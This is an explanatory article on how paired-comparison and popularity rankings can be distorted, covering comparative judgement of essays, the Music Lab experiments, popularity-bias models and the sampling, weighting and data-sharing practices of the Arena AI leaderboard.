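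Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and C beats A 73% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, the three end up with equal ratings, which is fair. If A and C never meet, A ends one point above B, and B one point above C. If A and B never meet, B comes first and A last. If A and C meet in only 10% of all matches, and the other two pairs in 45% each, A still ends about one point above C. That gap implies that A should win 74% of their matches, but C actually wins 73% of them.

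Favouring the leaders changes the schedule in this way. A competitor who does well against strong opponents but often poorly against weak ones will rise as leaders become a larger part of its schedule, without playing any better. Its new position then changes the next round's schedule, which feeds the loop. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan assume fixed chances of meeting in their proof, but they argue that the dependence on the schedule helps explain why ratings may never settle when organisers choose opponents based on current ratings.

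A change in the mix of tasks causes a similar problem. A chatbot might win 70% of its comparisons on programming questions and 40% on everything else. If programming makes up 20% of the questions, it wins 46% overall and ranks below average. If programming later grew to 60%, it would win 58%, but its score would hardly move if visitors seldom saw it because of its early rank. The leaders' scores would keep up with the new mix. This is a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows visitors some models far more often than others.

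### Reliability figures that are too high

Organisers usually check a ranking with a measure of reliability, but choosing pairs based on results can distort that measure too. The best evidence of this comes from adaptive comparative judgement, a method of assessing students' work in which software pairs pieces that seem similar in quality. The method applies the argument about close contests, and its supporters reported higher reliability than for conventional marking.

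The usual measure estimates how much of the spread in the scores is real. If $V$ is the variance of the estimated scores and $E$ is the average of their squared standard errors, then

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V-E}{V}$$

Scale separation reliability is the share of the variance in estimated scores that remains after subtracting the average squared standard error. With a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.5, it is 0.875. The formula counts all the remaining variance as real differences in quality. If the choice of pairs created 2 of those 4 units of variance, the true figure is only 0.375.

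A schedule can create differences between essays that are equally good. In an extreme case, the software pairs such essays at random in the first round, then compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers because these now seem similar. The first-round winners have won every comparison between the two groups, so a BTL fit pushes the groups apart, as with the two chess clubs linked by a single match, and a penalty on extreme scores only limits the distance. If the schedule had allowed rematches between the groups, the losers would have won about half of them and the gap would have closed. Real software separates essays less strictly, but it still makes the rematches that could correct early luck less common.

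In *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* (2015), Bramley used simulations to argue that the published reliability figures were inflated in this way. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (2017), Vitello and Bramley compared adaptive with non-adaptive judging on English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Judges also compared every pair in a subset of the essays to produce a scale unaffected by adaptive pairing. The results supported the view that the standard coefficient can overstate reliability when pairing is adaptive.

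*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that the criticism led the company Digital Assess to make its scheduling less adaptive. The paper also reports that Swiss tournaments, which pair competitors with similar records, can greatly increase the bias too, and that the penalties now in use don't remove it. Kimbell's *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2021) describes the dispute and the modified algorithm that the software's developers produced in response.

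### Conditions for favouring the leaders

Favouring the leaders helps only when the decision depends on the top places alone. If errors lower down also matter, as they do for rejected applicants who use their rank to decide whether to try again, saving comparisons harms the people ranked there. In the simulations by Ahnert and colleagues, this harm fell on members of the disadvantaged group. The judges must also not share a bias, or the organiser will only become more certain about the wrong leaders.

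Favouring the leaders helps only when early results are good enough to identify the contenders. A competitor that beats typical opponents 70% of the time will lose its first comparison 30% of the time, most of its first five 16% of the time, and most of its first 15 only 5% of the time. The algorithm by Heckel and colleagues guards against misleading early results by ruling nobody out until the evidence is strong. The greedy rule that Nie and colleagues simulated could permanently overlook the best option.

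Extra comparisons should go to competitors near the cut, not simply to those at the top, unless the organiser wants only the best one or two. The formulas of Heckel and colleagues also imply that targeting comparisons this way helps only if competitors' strengths are spread out.

Favouring the leaders helps only when one score per competitor describes the results reasonably well and the tasks stay much the same. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan offer a statistic for how far a game departs from a single order of strength. When the departure is large, drawing opponents at random from the whole field at least ensures that every win ratio measures performance against the same field.

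Finally, the organiser needs some comparisons chosen without using earlier results. Vitello and Bramley needed such a set to judge how far adaptive pairing had stretched their scale. A reliability figure calculated only from the favoured comparisons cannot replace it.

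## When popularity is a guide to quality

Bestseller lists, music charts and search results also rank things by repeated choices, but people choose from a displayed list rather than in arranged contests. Each choice can change the order that the next person sees.

A judge who compares two essays reads both, but someone who picks the first song on a chart may never have reached the thirtieth. The thirtieth song still falls further behind, just as if the listener had heard it and disliked it. In paired contests, rank affects how often a competitor takes part but need not affect who wins. On a list, an item gets chosen more often just for being near the top, because people pay less attention as they read down. A win ratio corrects for unequal numbers of comparisons, but the effect of list position is harder to remove because the owner of a list usually can't tell how often people considered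 an item and passed it over.

A popularity ranking can stay in the wrong order even when people choose sensibly. Suppose people read down a list and take the first item that is good enough for them. *Sequential choice and self-reinforcing rankings* (Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three items that are good enough for 80%, 60% and 40% of people. If the worst item comes first, 40% take it. The next item gets 60% of the remaining 60%, or 36%, and the best item gets 80% of the last 24%, or 19%. The reversed order matches the number of people who choose each item, so it can last forever. In any order, 95% of people find something good enough, so visitors lose only a little time, but the maker of the best item loses three quarters of the customers it would have if listed first.

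The better item is usually more likely to end up first. In another of their examples, 70% of students choose textbook A when it leads, 60% choose textbook B when it leads, and 55% choose A when the two are tied. From a tie, A goes ahead with probability 0.55 and then has a 4/7 chance of never being caught. B goes ahead with probability 0.45 and then has a 1/3 chance of never being caught. The probability of taking a permanent lead from any given tie is therefore 0.314 for A and 0.15 for B, so A ends up as the permanent leader 0.314/(0.314 + 0.15) = 68% of the time.

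### The Music Lab

As with the Pólya urn, a single run of a music chart can't show whether a hit was good or lucky. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this problem by running the same market several times in parallel. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States, and offered them 48 songs by bands almost nobody knew. Participants saw a menu of bands and songs, clicked a song to hear it, rated it and could then download it for free.

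The researchers assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which could not see other people's choices. They divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world started with every song at zero downloads and ran separately from the others. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, so quality here means what these participants liked when they chose alone.

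They did this twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person, so only the download counts showed which songs were popular. In the second, the songs appeared in one column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, although the songs and the kind of people were the same. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

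Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, which fits the idea that position strengthens the effect of the counts. But the participants also differed. Women made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second, because Salganik and colleagues had recruited from different parts of a website. Comparisons within each experiment don't have this weakness, since people were assigned to the conditions at random.

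The typical participant listened to only one song and downloaded none, so the choice of what to hear was important. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Once they had heard a song, participants seem to have relied on their own taste to decide whether to keep it.

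A recent experiment in which people made things as well as chose them supports this. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, asked 1,008 people to pick a small black-and-white picture from a set of up to 12, edit it and add the result to the set. Success was more unequal when people could see how often others had picked each picture. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every picture has the same share and approaches 1 when one has everything, was 0.69, against 0.61 without this information. Following popularity mostly replaced choosing at random rather than choosing on merit, yet the pictures still became less varied, and new raters found them less attractive and less creative during the first 48 of 60 rounds. The difference in ratings shrank or reversed at the end, but the reversal could be chance.

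### Whether a wrong leader falls back

People may not copy others enough to keep an inferior option in the lead. As in the urn models, option A keeps its share *x* of past choices only if the next person chooses it with a probability of at least *x*. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives an example in which 15% of people would choose A on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If the next group compromises halfway between its own taste and the crowd's choices, 55% choose A. A's overall share drops to 75%, which puts less pressure on the third group to choose it, and the better option, B, eventually takes the lead.

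Experiments on conformity suggest that most people copy too little to keep a wrong answer in the lead. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies, participants heard several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and 37% of their own answers were then wrong. When one person gave the right answer, this fell to 9%. So a wrong answer that began as unanimous would soon lose its majority if each new person could hear all the answers so far.

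Van de Rijt then looked at whether rankings in the Music Lab's worlds had been moving towards quality. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated the ranking in each half with the independent group's ranking. Because small samples are noisy, he also calculated the correlation for samples of the same size from people who had chosen alone.

| Average correlation with quality | First half | Second half | People choosing alone, second half |
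|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (random order) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2 (sorted by downloads) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. It had almost caught up where songs were listed in random order, but not where popular songs came first. This is consistent with what Salganik and colleagues found about inequality and unpredictability, which hardly changed during the experiment. Their measures concern the size of a song's share, and the better song can lead by very different margins in different worlds.

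In a harsher test, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the chart partway through, so that the most popular song got the lowest position and download count and the least popular song got the highest. This put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs. According to van de Rijt, the better song then gained ground in all 20, and among later participants the best song was again getting more downloads than the worst in both worlds. The false chart still weakened the link between appeal and popularity and reduced the total number of downloads.

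None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the process would end, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people. They made seven choices, each between two options such as wallpapers, pieces of music or ideas for helping the environment. In each pair, 31% to 41% of people who chose alone preferred option A. Other participants saw false starting counts that gave A about 93% of the choices, followed by the real choices as they came in. About half of the first 100 people chose A. In all seven pairs, B eventually took the lead and kept it.

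The result changed when popularity also decided what people could see. About 550 participants saw only the options that two randomly picked earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen A, the computer recorded a choice of A without asking. If *c* is the chance that someone who sees both options picks A, then

$$P(\text{next choice is A}) = x^2 + 2x(1-x)\,c$$

This is at least *x* whenever *c* is at least one half. An option with 93% of past choices therefore needs 50% of the real decisions to keep its share, instead of 93%. A got more than half of the real decisions in two of the seven cases (54% and 55%), the same two in which the inferior option stayed ahead. Van de Rijt concludes that limits on what people can see or choose do more to keep inferior options popular than the urge to follow a crowd.

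### Mixing popularity with judgement

If many people have already looked for good items, following popularity saves effort and may lead to better choices than searching alone. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) uses a model to find out when this happens.

They give each of 1,000 items a quality $q_i$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. At each step, with probability $1-b$, someone chooses by quality, so that an item twice as good is twice as likely to be chosen. With probability $b$, someone chooses by popularity, and the chance falls with the item's current rank $r_i$. The total chance that item *i* gets the next choice is

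$$P_i=(1-b)\,\frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j}+b\,\frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}$$

Each choice adds one to the item's count, and the program updates the ranks. When the exponent $\alpha$, called the exploration cost, is 0, a popularity-based choice is a random pick from the whole list. At high values, nearly everyone who chooses by popularity takes the top item. Each simulation ran for 100 million choices and recorded the average quality of the chosen items. The average is 2/3 if everybody chooses by quality and 1/2, no better than picking at random, if everybody chooses by popularity.

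| Exploration cost α | First place's share of popularity-based choices | Mix with the highest average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | No popularity-based choices |
| 1 | 13% | About 30% popularity-based choices |
| 3 | 83% | No popularity-based choices |

When exploration is easy, popularity-based choices spread over good and bad items, so they only dilute the choices based on quality. When exploration is very hard, the ranking settles too early. An item that gets ahead in the first few choices receives 83% of later popularity-based choices, while even the best item receives only about 0.2% of the quality-based ones. The early leader is typically no better than an item one person would have picked alone, so copying it brings no gain.

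Popularity helps only in a narrow range around $\alpha=1$. If the ranking were perfect, popularity-based choices there would have an average quality of about 0.87, well above 2/3, but the actual ranking is not perfect. With 30% popularity-based choices, the formula gives an item in place *r* about $0.0014\,q+0.04/r$ of all choices. An item in the first four places therefore can't be overtaken by the next item, however much better the next item is. At 20th place, the next item can overtake if its quality is 0.07 higher. About half of the popularity-based choices go to places below the 20th, where the order mostly reflects quality.

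The exact mix shouldn't be taken literally. In a preprint under the same title, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) simulated a hundredth as many choices per run and found the best average quality with about 40% popularity-based choices. The published version also shows that some popularity bias does little harm if the aim is to rank everything correctly. The correlation between popularity and quality falls as $b$ rises, but it stays fairly high over a wide range and drops to zero only when nobody chooses by quality. The worst errors can still be at the top of the ranking, where most people look.

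### People who inspect before they choose

In this model, someone who follows popularity never judges the item, whereas the Music Lab participants listened before they downloaded. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, assume that every user inspects *K* items and takes the best of them. The chance of inspecting an item falls with its popularity rank by the same power law, $r^{-\alpha}$. Under these assumptions, concentrating inspections strongly on the top-ranked items can help the better one win.

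Suppose 1,000 items are ranked correctly except that the best two are swapped. With *K* = 2 and $\alpha=1$, about 25% of users inspect the leader and 13% inspect the best item, but only 2% inspect both. The leader gets 23% of the choices and the best item 13%, so the wrong order persists. With $\alpha=3$, 61% of users inspect both and choose the better one. The best item then gets 63% of the choices and the leader 37%, so the best item overtakes it.

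Gaeta and colleagues found the same pattern for whole rankings. If people inspect items at random, inspecting *K* = 2 items is enough for the popularity ranking to match the quality ranking eventually, but the average quality of their choices is low. With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, people must inspect a disproportionately large number of items to guarantee that the rankings match. With $\alpha$ above 1, a small *K* is enough, but as $\alpha$ grows, the best item takes almost the whole market.

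They also added naive users who take the bestseller. In the example with $\alpha=3$, the best item can no longer catch up once more than about a fifth of users do this. The general model also has a threshold beyond which the other users can't restore the right order, however carefully they choose. This explains most of the disagreement with Ciampaglia and colleagues, whose popularity-based choosers behave much like naive users when $\alpha$ is high. Focusing narrowly on the leading items helps if users compare them, but does harm if users merely copy others' choices.

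### Separating popularity from quality

A platform can also try to learn which items are good and list those first, whatever their current counts. But it sees what people choose, not how much they enjoy it. In the model by Tennenholtz and colleagues, an item's pull is the sum of its quality, its popularity and the advantage of its position. If the list shows a single item with a pull of *d*, the chance that someone chooses it is the BTL chance of winning with a lead of *d*.

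Item A may have a quality of 0.2 and a popularity effect of 0.6, and item B the reverse. The two numbers add up to 0.8 for both items, so 69% of people choose each one when it is in the same position. The researchers assume that the popularity effect grows with the number of choices up to some unknown limit. Once both items have reached their limits, a platform can learn only the two sums, even from millions more choices. The researchers prove that, in general, a platform may not be able to identify the better item, even if it already knows the effect of position.

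Tennenholtz and colleagues measure the harm from popularity bias by regret, the total quality that users lose compared with the best possible policy. When a ranking is based on raw popularity, regret grows in proportion to the number of users, so the average loss never disappears. A platform can do better if its users and lists vary enough to separate the effect of popularity from that of quality. For this case, they designed a method that rates items with little evidence optimistically and explores them until it has learned enough. The average loss then shrinks towards zero.

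Popularity bias is useful once the platform has found a good item, so the method doesn't try to make users ignore popularity. If B were shown alone and people cared only about its quality, 65% would choose it. If B also became popular enough to gain an effect of 0.6, 77% would choose it, and more people would enjoy the better item. Mistaking popularity for quality also does less harm where popularity itself adds to people's enjoyment, as it can with films.

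### The few get richer

More exploration would not correct every error. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) describes a case in which a popularity ranking favours a class of items because the class is small. Suppose a search returns 20 news sources, 3 left-leaning and 17 right-leaning. Equal numbers of readers want left-leaning and right-leaning news, and the rest click on whatever ranks high. The left-leaning readers concentrate their clicks on three sources, which rise quickly, while the right-leaning readers spread theirs over 17. The three sources then also attract the indifferent readers, although no source is better than another.

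The researchers tested this with 786 people and 20 pictures of cats and dogs, shown as a column of buttons. About 55% of the participants called themselves dog people, 30% cat people and 15% neither. The dog pictures started at the bottom. The order stayed fixed for some groups, while for others each click could move a picture up.

| Dog pictures among the 20 | Clicks on dogs, fixed order | Clicks on dogs, popularity order | Popularity order, simulated |
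|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% | 75% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% | 67% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% | 60% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% | 47% |

With a fixed order, 17 dog pictures drew more clicks than three, as expected. When the pictures were ordered by popularity, three drew more than 17. Eight drew more than three, which the model does not predict, but the group shown eight happened to include more dog people. The last column shows averages over 1,000 simulations that used the fitted model and the same mix of people in each group. In this model, each step up the list multiplies a picture's chance of a click by 1.22, so the top picture of 20 is about 44 times as likely to be clicked as an equally appealing one at the bottom.

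Each group in the experiment went through the process only once, so the experiment alone couldn't rule out luck. The simulations support Germano and colleagues' main point, that the effect is a systematic error and not noise. Averaging many Music Lab worlds would cancel much of the early luck, because it favours different songs in different worlds. But the smaller class gains in nearly every run, so averaging more runs doesn't remove the error. Paired contests largely avoid this error, because a dog picture that meets a cat picture doesn't have to share its supporters with 16 other dogs.

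The effect could undermine attempts to remove bad items. If many readers want misleading news, banning some of its sources can push the remaining ones up the list, and their total traffic may grow. Similarly, adding items of a rare kind to encourage exploration can reduce that kind's total clicks. Germano and colleagues suggest tracking the number of items in each class and adjusting for it when clicks affect the ranking.

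### What popularity has to carry

Popularity can indicate quality only if some people choose by their own judgement. The researchers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about people who follow the crowd.

| Work | What people who follow popularity do | Can a worse item stay in front? |
|---|---|---|
| Ciampaglia and colleagues | Choose by rank without judging | Yes, especially when attention is narrow |
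| Gaeta and colleagues | Inspect popular items and take the best | Yes with mild popularity bias, rarely with strong bias unless many users are naive |
| van de Rijt, both options visible | Weigh the counts against their own taste | No, in all seven cases |
| van de Rijt, popularity decides what is visible | Often have no choice | Yes, in two of seven cases |
| Tennenholtz and colleagues | Add popularity to quality | Yes, unless the platform explores |

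Exploration therefore matters most where people can't reach the low-ranked items by themselves. A platform can estimate how narrow attention is by measuring how fast clicks fall with position, and Ciampaglia and colleagues propose setting the weight of popularity accordingly. But at $\alpha=3$, giving popularity no weight works best in their model, while such narrow attention is useful in Gaeta and colleagues' model. The platform therefore also needs to know whether people compare what they see or simply take the top item.

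For popularity to reflect quality, people must also be able to judge an item before their choice counts. A listener can hear a song before downloading it, but a viewer can't judge a video until after clicking on it. If clicks determine the ranking, popularity mostly measures how attractive items looked before people opened them. Counting a choice only after people have tried the item, as the Music Lab did with downloads, makes popularity a better measure of quality.

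## The Arena leaderboard of AI models

Arena ranks AI models by the votes of visitors, who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. A model's fame therefore can't easily sway a vote the way a song's fame can on a music chart. But Arena has often shown the leading models more than the others, so a high rank has brought a model more comparisons, which Arena calls battles.

### From a vote to a score

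Arena's *How It Works* explains that the site reveals the names of both models after a visitor votes. Arena counts only votes cast before the visitor sees the names. Some visitors try to get around this by asking a model who made it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena uses an AI classifier to find these conversations and discards them, which removes less than 4% of all votes.

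Researchers launched the site in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which then shortened its name to Arena. The site used Elo ratings at first and now fits a BTL model to its votes. The scores follow the chess convention, in which a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning, so a lead of 1 on the BTL scale equals about 174 Arena points.

The leading models have very similar scores. In the first week of September 2026, the first model had 1,507 points, the tenth at least 1,492 and the twentieth 1,482, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A model with a 15-point lead over another wins about 52% of their battles.

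### The sampling rules

In the paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the organisers proposed a sampling method that ignores rank. A pair's chance of being drawn depends on how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty about its win rate. If $v$ is the variance of the pair's results and $n$ is the number of times it has met, then

$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}-\sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}}$$

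Under this sampling method, a pair with 100 battles is about 31 times as likely to come up as a pair with 1,000 if their results are equally variable. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the site used it.

LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, updated its written policy in May 2024. The policy had no sampling figures, and in it LMSYS promised only to collect votes on each new model until its rating stabilised. According to Singh and colleagues, a policy from December 2024 included a promise of a consistent sampling rate for all models.

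LMArena (2025) published its sampling weights in May. A model had a weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and 1 after that. Models in the top ten had a weight of 3, "to ensure the best community experience". The best model from each of the top ten providers had a weight of 1, to keep the battles varied.

Suppose 38 models are active, with ten in the top ten, three new and 25 others. The weights add up to 70 and each battle needs two models, so a new model appears in about 14% of battles, a top-ten model in 9% and any other model in 3%. Loop strength under this rule is zero at most ranks, because a model that moves from 30th place to 11th appears in no more battles than before. But a model that drops from tenth to 11th appears in two thirds fewer.

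The high weight for new models limits the effect of early luck, because every model gets 3,000 votes whatever its rank. After 3,000 votes, the standard-error formula for evenly matched competitors gives a score a 95% confidence interval of about ±12 points. This interval is too wide to separate tenth place from twentieth in the September 2026 table, so under the 2025 rule chance would have decided which models got the extra battles. But the models just outside the top ten would have kept collecting votes and could have moved back up.

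Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) replaced the numbers with a general description. Sampling is "typically uniform", with adjustments such as more battles for new or leading models. Arena now lists a new model only after at least 1,000 votes, which give an interval of about ±22 points, and it usually collects more. In an undated and probably later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena no longer mentions new or leading models and allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", so nobody can calculate the strength of the feedback loop from the published rule.

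The changelog entries for 1 to 26 October 2026, and those for 4 November to 3 December in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), contain no change to how Arena samples or weights battles. The main change in November was to a separate ranking of how well AI agents carry out tasks. Arena tied the scores in that ranking to a fixed set of established models, so that an agent's score doesn't drop just because the field improves.

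### Who got the battles

Singh and colleagues studied how the site worked in practice, using 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely.

To measure how often the Arena sampled each provider's models, they collected about 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025. For each provider, they recorded the largest share of battles that any one of its models appeared in on a single day. This was 34% for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. If 38 models had shared the battles equally, each would have appeared in about 5%.

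These figures are peaks, so they exaggerate the usual differences. The highest of many noisy daily figures tends to be too high, and a company's peak would have been higher if it released a model in those months. But chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. This answers the charge that it favours certain companies, but it also confirms that a higher rank brought a model more battles, which is the first step in the feedback loop.

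The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models. Singh and colleagues estimate that proprietary models received 61.4%, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama, and put the true share at 40.9%. The study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so most of this dispute is about what counts as open.

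The shares also depend on how many models each group had. The study covers 243 public models, of which 119 are proprietary, 83 open-weight and 41 fully open-source. A proprietary model therefore received on average about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as a fully open-source one. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much data as the leading academic and non-profit labs.

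A separate problem is that some companies privately tested many variants of a model, 27 in Meta's case, and could choose to publish only the best score. Arena says this adds about 11 points to the score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

### Retired models

Under the rules of May 2025, Arena could retire a model with 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models, or if more than three providers offered models with strictly higher Arena scores at the same or a lower price. Arena could therefore stop sampling a model because of its low rank.

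By April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models, 88% of the open-weight ones and 89% of the fully open-source ones. That left about 24 proprietary, ten open-weight and four or five fully open-source models active. Arena has kept a public list of all retired models since June 2025.

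Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring a model can distort a ranking. Four models fought 1,000 battles that mostly involved one kind of task, then another 1,000 that gradually shifted to a second kind. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D retired halfway, it missed the later battles, which suited it better. A and D then ranked lower, and B and C higher, than in a run where all four stayed. Arena's mix of requests also changes. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44% between April 2023 and January 2025.

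Another simulation ran 2,000 battles between seven models. The BTL fit ranked the models correctly when any two could be paired, but misplaced the bottom four when each was paired with only a few others.

These examples show that retirement can distort a ranking, but the researchers chose the win rates and schedules themselves, so the results don't measure how wrong Arena's ranking was. A single retirement also matters less among hundreds of models than among four. Arena confirmed in August 2025 that battles against retired models still count towards the scores of the others. A retired model therefore keeps its old links in the comparison graph but can't form new ones.

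### Giving rare battles more weight

In July 2025, Arena began to weight each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind appear, so a battle between two models that seldom meet counts for more than one between two models that meet often. LMArena published the code for this weighting in December 2025.

If the BTL model is right, weighting only makes the scores noisier. Weighting helps when a single score per model can't describe the results, as in the earlier circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time. Suppose A and B meet 450 times, B and C meet 450 times, and A and C meet 100 times. Weighting by pair makes each battle between A and C count 4.5 times, so every pair has a total weight of 450.

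| Method | A's lead over C, in Arena points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every battle counts once | 180 | ±38 |
| Rare battles count more | 0 | ±42 |
| Even schedule, 333 battles per pair | 0 | ±27 |

With the weights, all three models tie, as they would under an even schedule. But the result for A and C depends on only 100 battles, and counting each one 4.5 times magnifies the effect of chance. The interval is therefore wider than without weights, and more than 1.5 times as wide as under an even schedule.

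When Arena introduced the method, it also reported wider intervals and more ties. The effect may be visible in the table from September 2026. Claude Fable 5, made by Anthropic, had 27,189 votes and an interval of ±5 points, while an older Anthropic model had 72,099 votes and an interval of ±4. Against evenly matched opponents whose scores were known exactly, those vote counts would give intervals of about ±4 and ±2.5. Some of the difference probably comes from the weights and some from errors in the opponents' scores.

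Since November 2025, Arena has published the range of places each model could hold given these intervals, next to its rank. This range is a better guide than the rank alone to whether a model is in the top ten.

### What the weights can't correct

Arena claims in its policy that its scores stay unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". This is true in a limited sense. If every pair of models has some chance of meeting, the weighted fit estimates the scores that an even schedule would produce, so extra battles for the leaders don't raise their scores.

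But weighting only helps if the models have met in enough battles. If A and C met only five times in the example, each of those battles would count 90 times, and the interval for the gap between them would be about ±180 points. If they never met, there would be no battles to weight, and A would finish far above C. The same problem affects retired models, which can't meet the models that arrived after they left. Their old battles can get more weight, but these still reflect the requests users made at the time.

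The claim also covers only the scores, not the intervals around them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) simulates four competitors whose results do not fit the BTL model. After comparing every pair ten times, the program chooses pairs based on earlier results 90% of the time and at random 10% of the time. The simulation estimates the scores that would result if all pairs were equally likely to be chosen, as Arena's method does. When the sampling is uneven, 90% confidence intervals can contain the true gaps between scores less than 90% of the time. Arena's large samples should make this less of a problem for established models than for new ones.

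An even schedule can also bias the ranking. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that BTL mispredicts votes between similar models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 times for models from the same lab. The researchers attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details in which they differ.

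If the factor applies to the gap in scores, a new version that would be expected to beat the old one 55% of the time beats it about 57% of the time. So when a lab keeps several versions on the site, its newest model faces some opponents against which small improvements count for more. Giving every pair equal weight doesn't remove this advantage, because the number of pairs depends on which models are on the site.

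### Battles in the middle of a conversation

The weights also can't correct a vote that depends on something other than the two answers. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats, where visitors talk to a model they have chosen, into battles between two randomly drawn models. It found that visitors were more likely to vote for a model from the same organisation as the one they had been talking to. They also favoured the answer on the left.

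In May 2026, Arena started counting these votes and added a term to the BTL model for each bias. Leaving out the term for position, the gap that determines the chance of winning becomes

$$d = s_i - s_j + c\,(o_i - o_j)$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if model *i* comes from the same organisation as the earlier conversation and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates $c$ from the votes together with the scores. A model whose lab wrote the earlier answers then has to win by more than $c$ to improve its score.

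Suppose two models are equally good, $c$ is 0.2, and 80% of the chats began with the first model's lab and 20% with the second's. The first model wins 55% of the battles in the first group and 45% in the second, or 53% overall. Without the correction, it would lead by about 21 Arena points if all votes came from such chats, more than the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

Without this term, popularity would feed back into the ranking even though the votes are anonymous. People choose well-known models for their chats, so the earlier answers come more often from the leading labs, and those labs' other models then have an advantage in the battle. The correction removes the average effect, so if visitors are more loyal to some labs than to others, a single value of $c$ corrects too little for those labs and too much for the rest.

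### From rank to training data and back

A longer feedback loop works through training data. A high rank brings a model more battles, which give its developer more requests and votes to train on. This training can improve the developer's next model and raise its rank. Success then changes the competitor itself, as when a popular video maker earns enough to make better videos.

A high rank also brings a model exposure outside the site. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) titled an announcement *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*. LMArena has told its visitors that their preferences have changed how developers train models and which models they release.

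Developers don't get equal access to the data. A company that runs its own model can see every request visitors send to that model, while one whose model runs on another firm's servers often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample. Recent requests may be useful because some are repeated. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. Arena now discards most copies of the most common requests, which removes about 10% of votes.

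Arena began selling AI labs detailed analyses based on its visitors' feedback in September 2025, and by June 2026 the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The estimates by Singh and colleagues of who receives Arena's data date from before this service.

To see how much Arena data can help, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the material drawn from Arena battles. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

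| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

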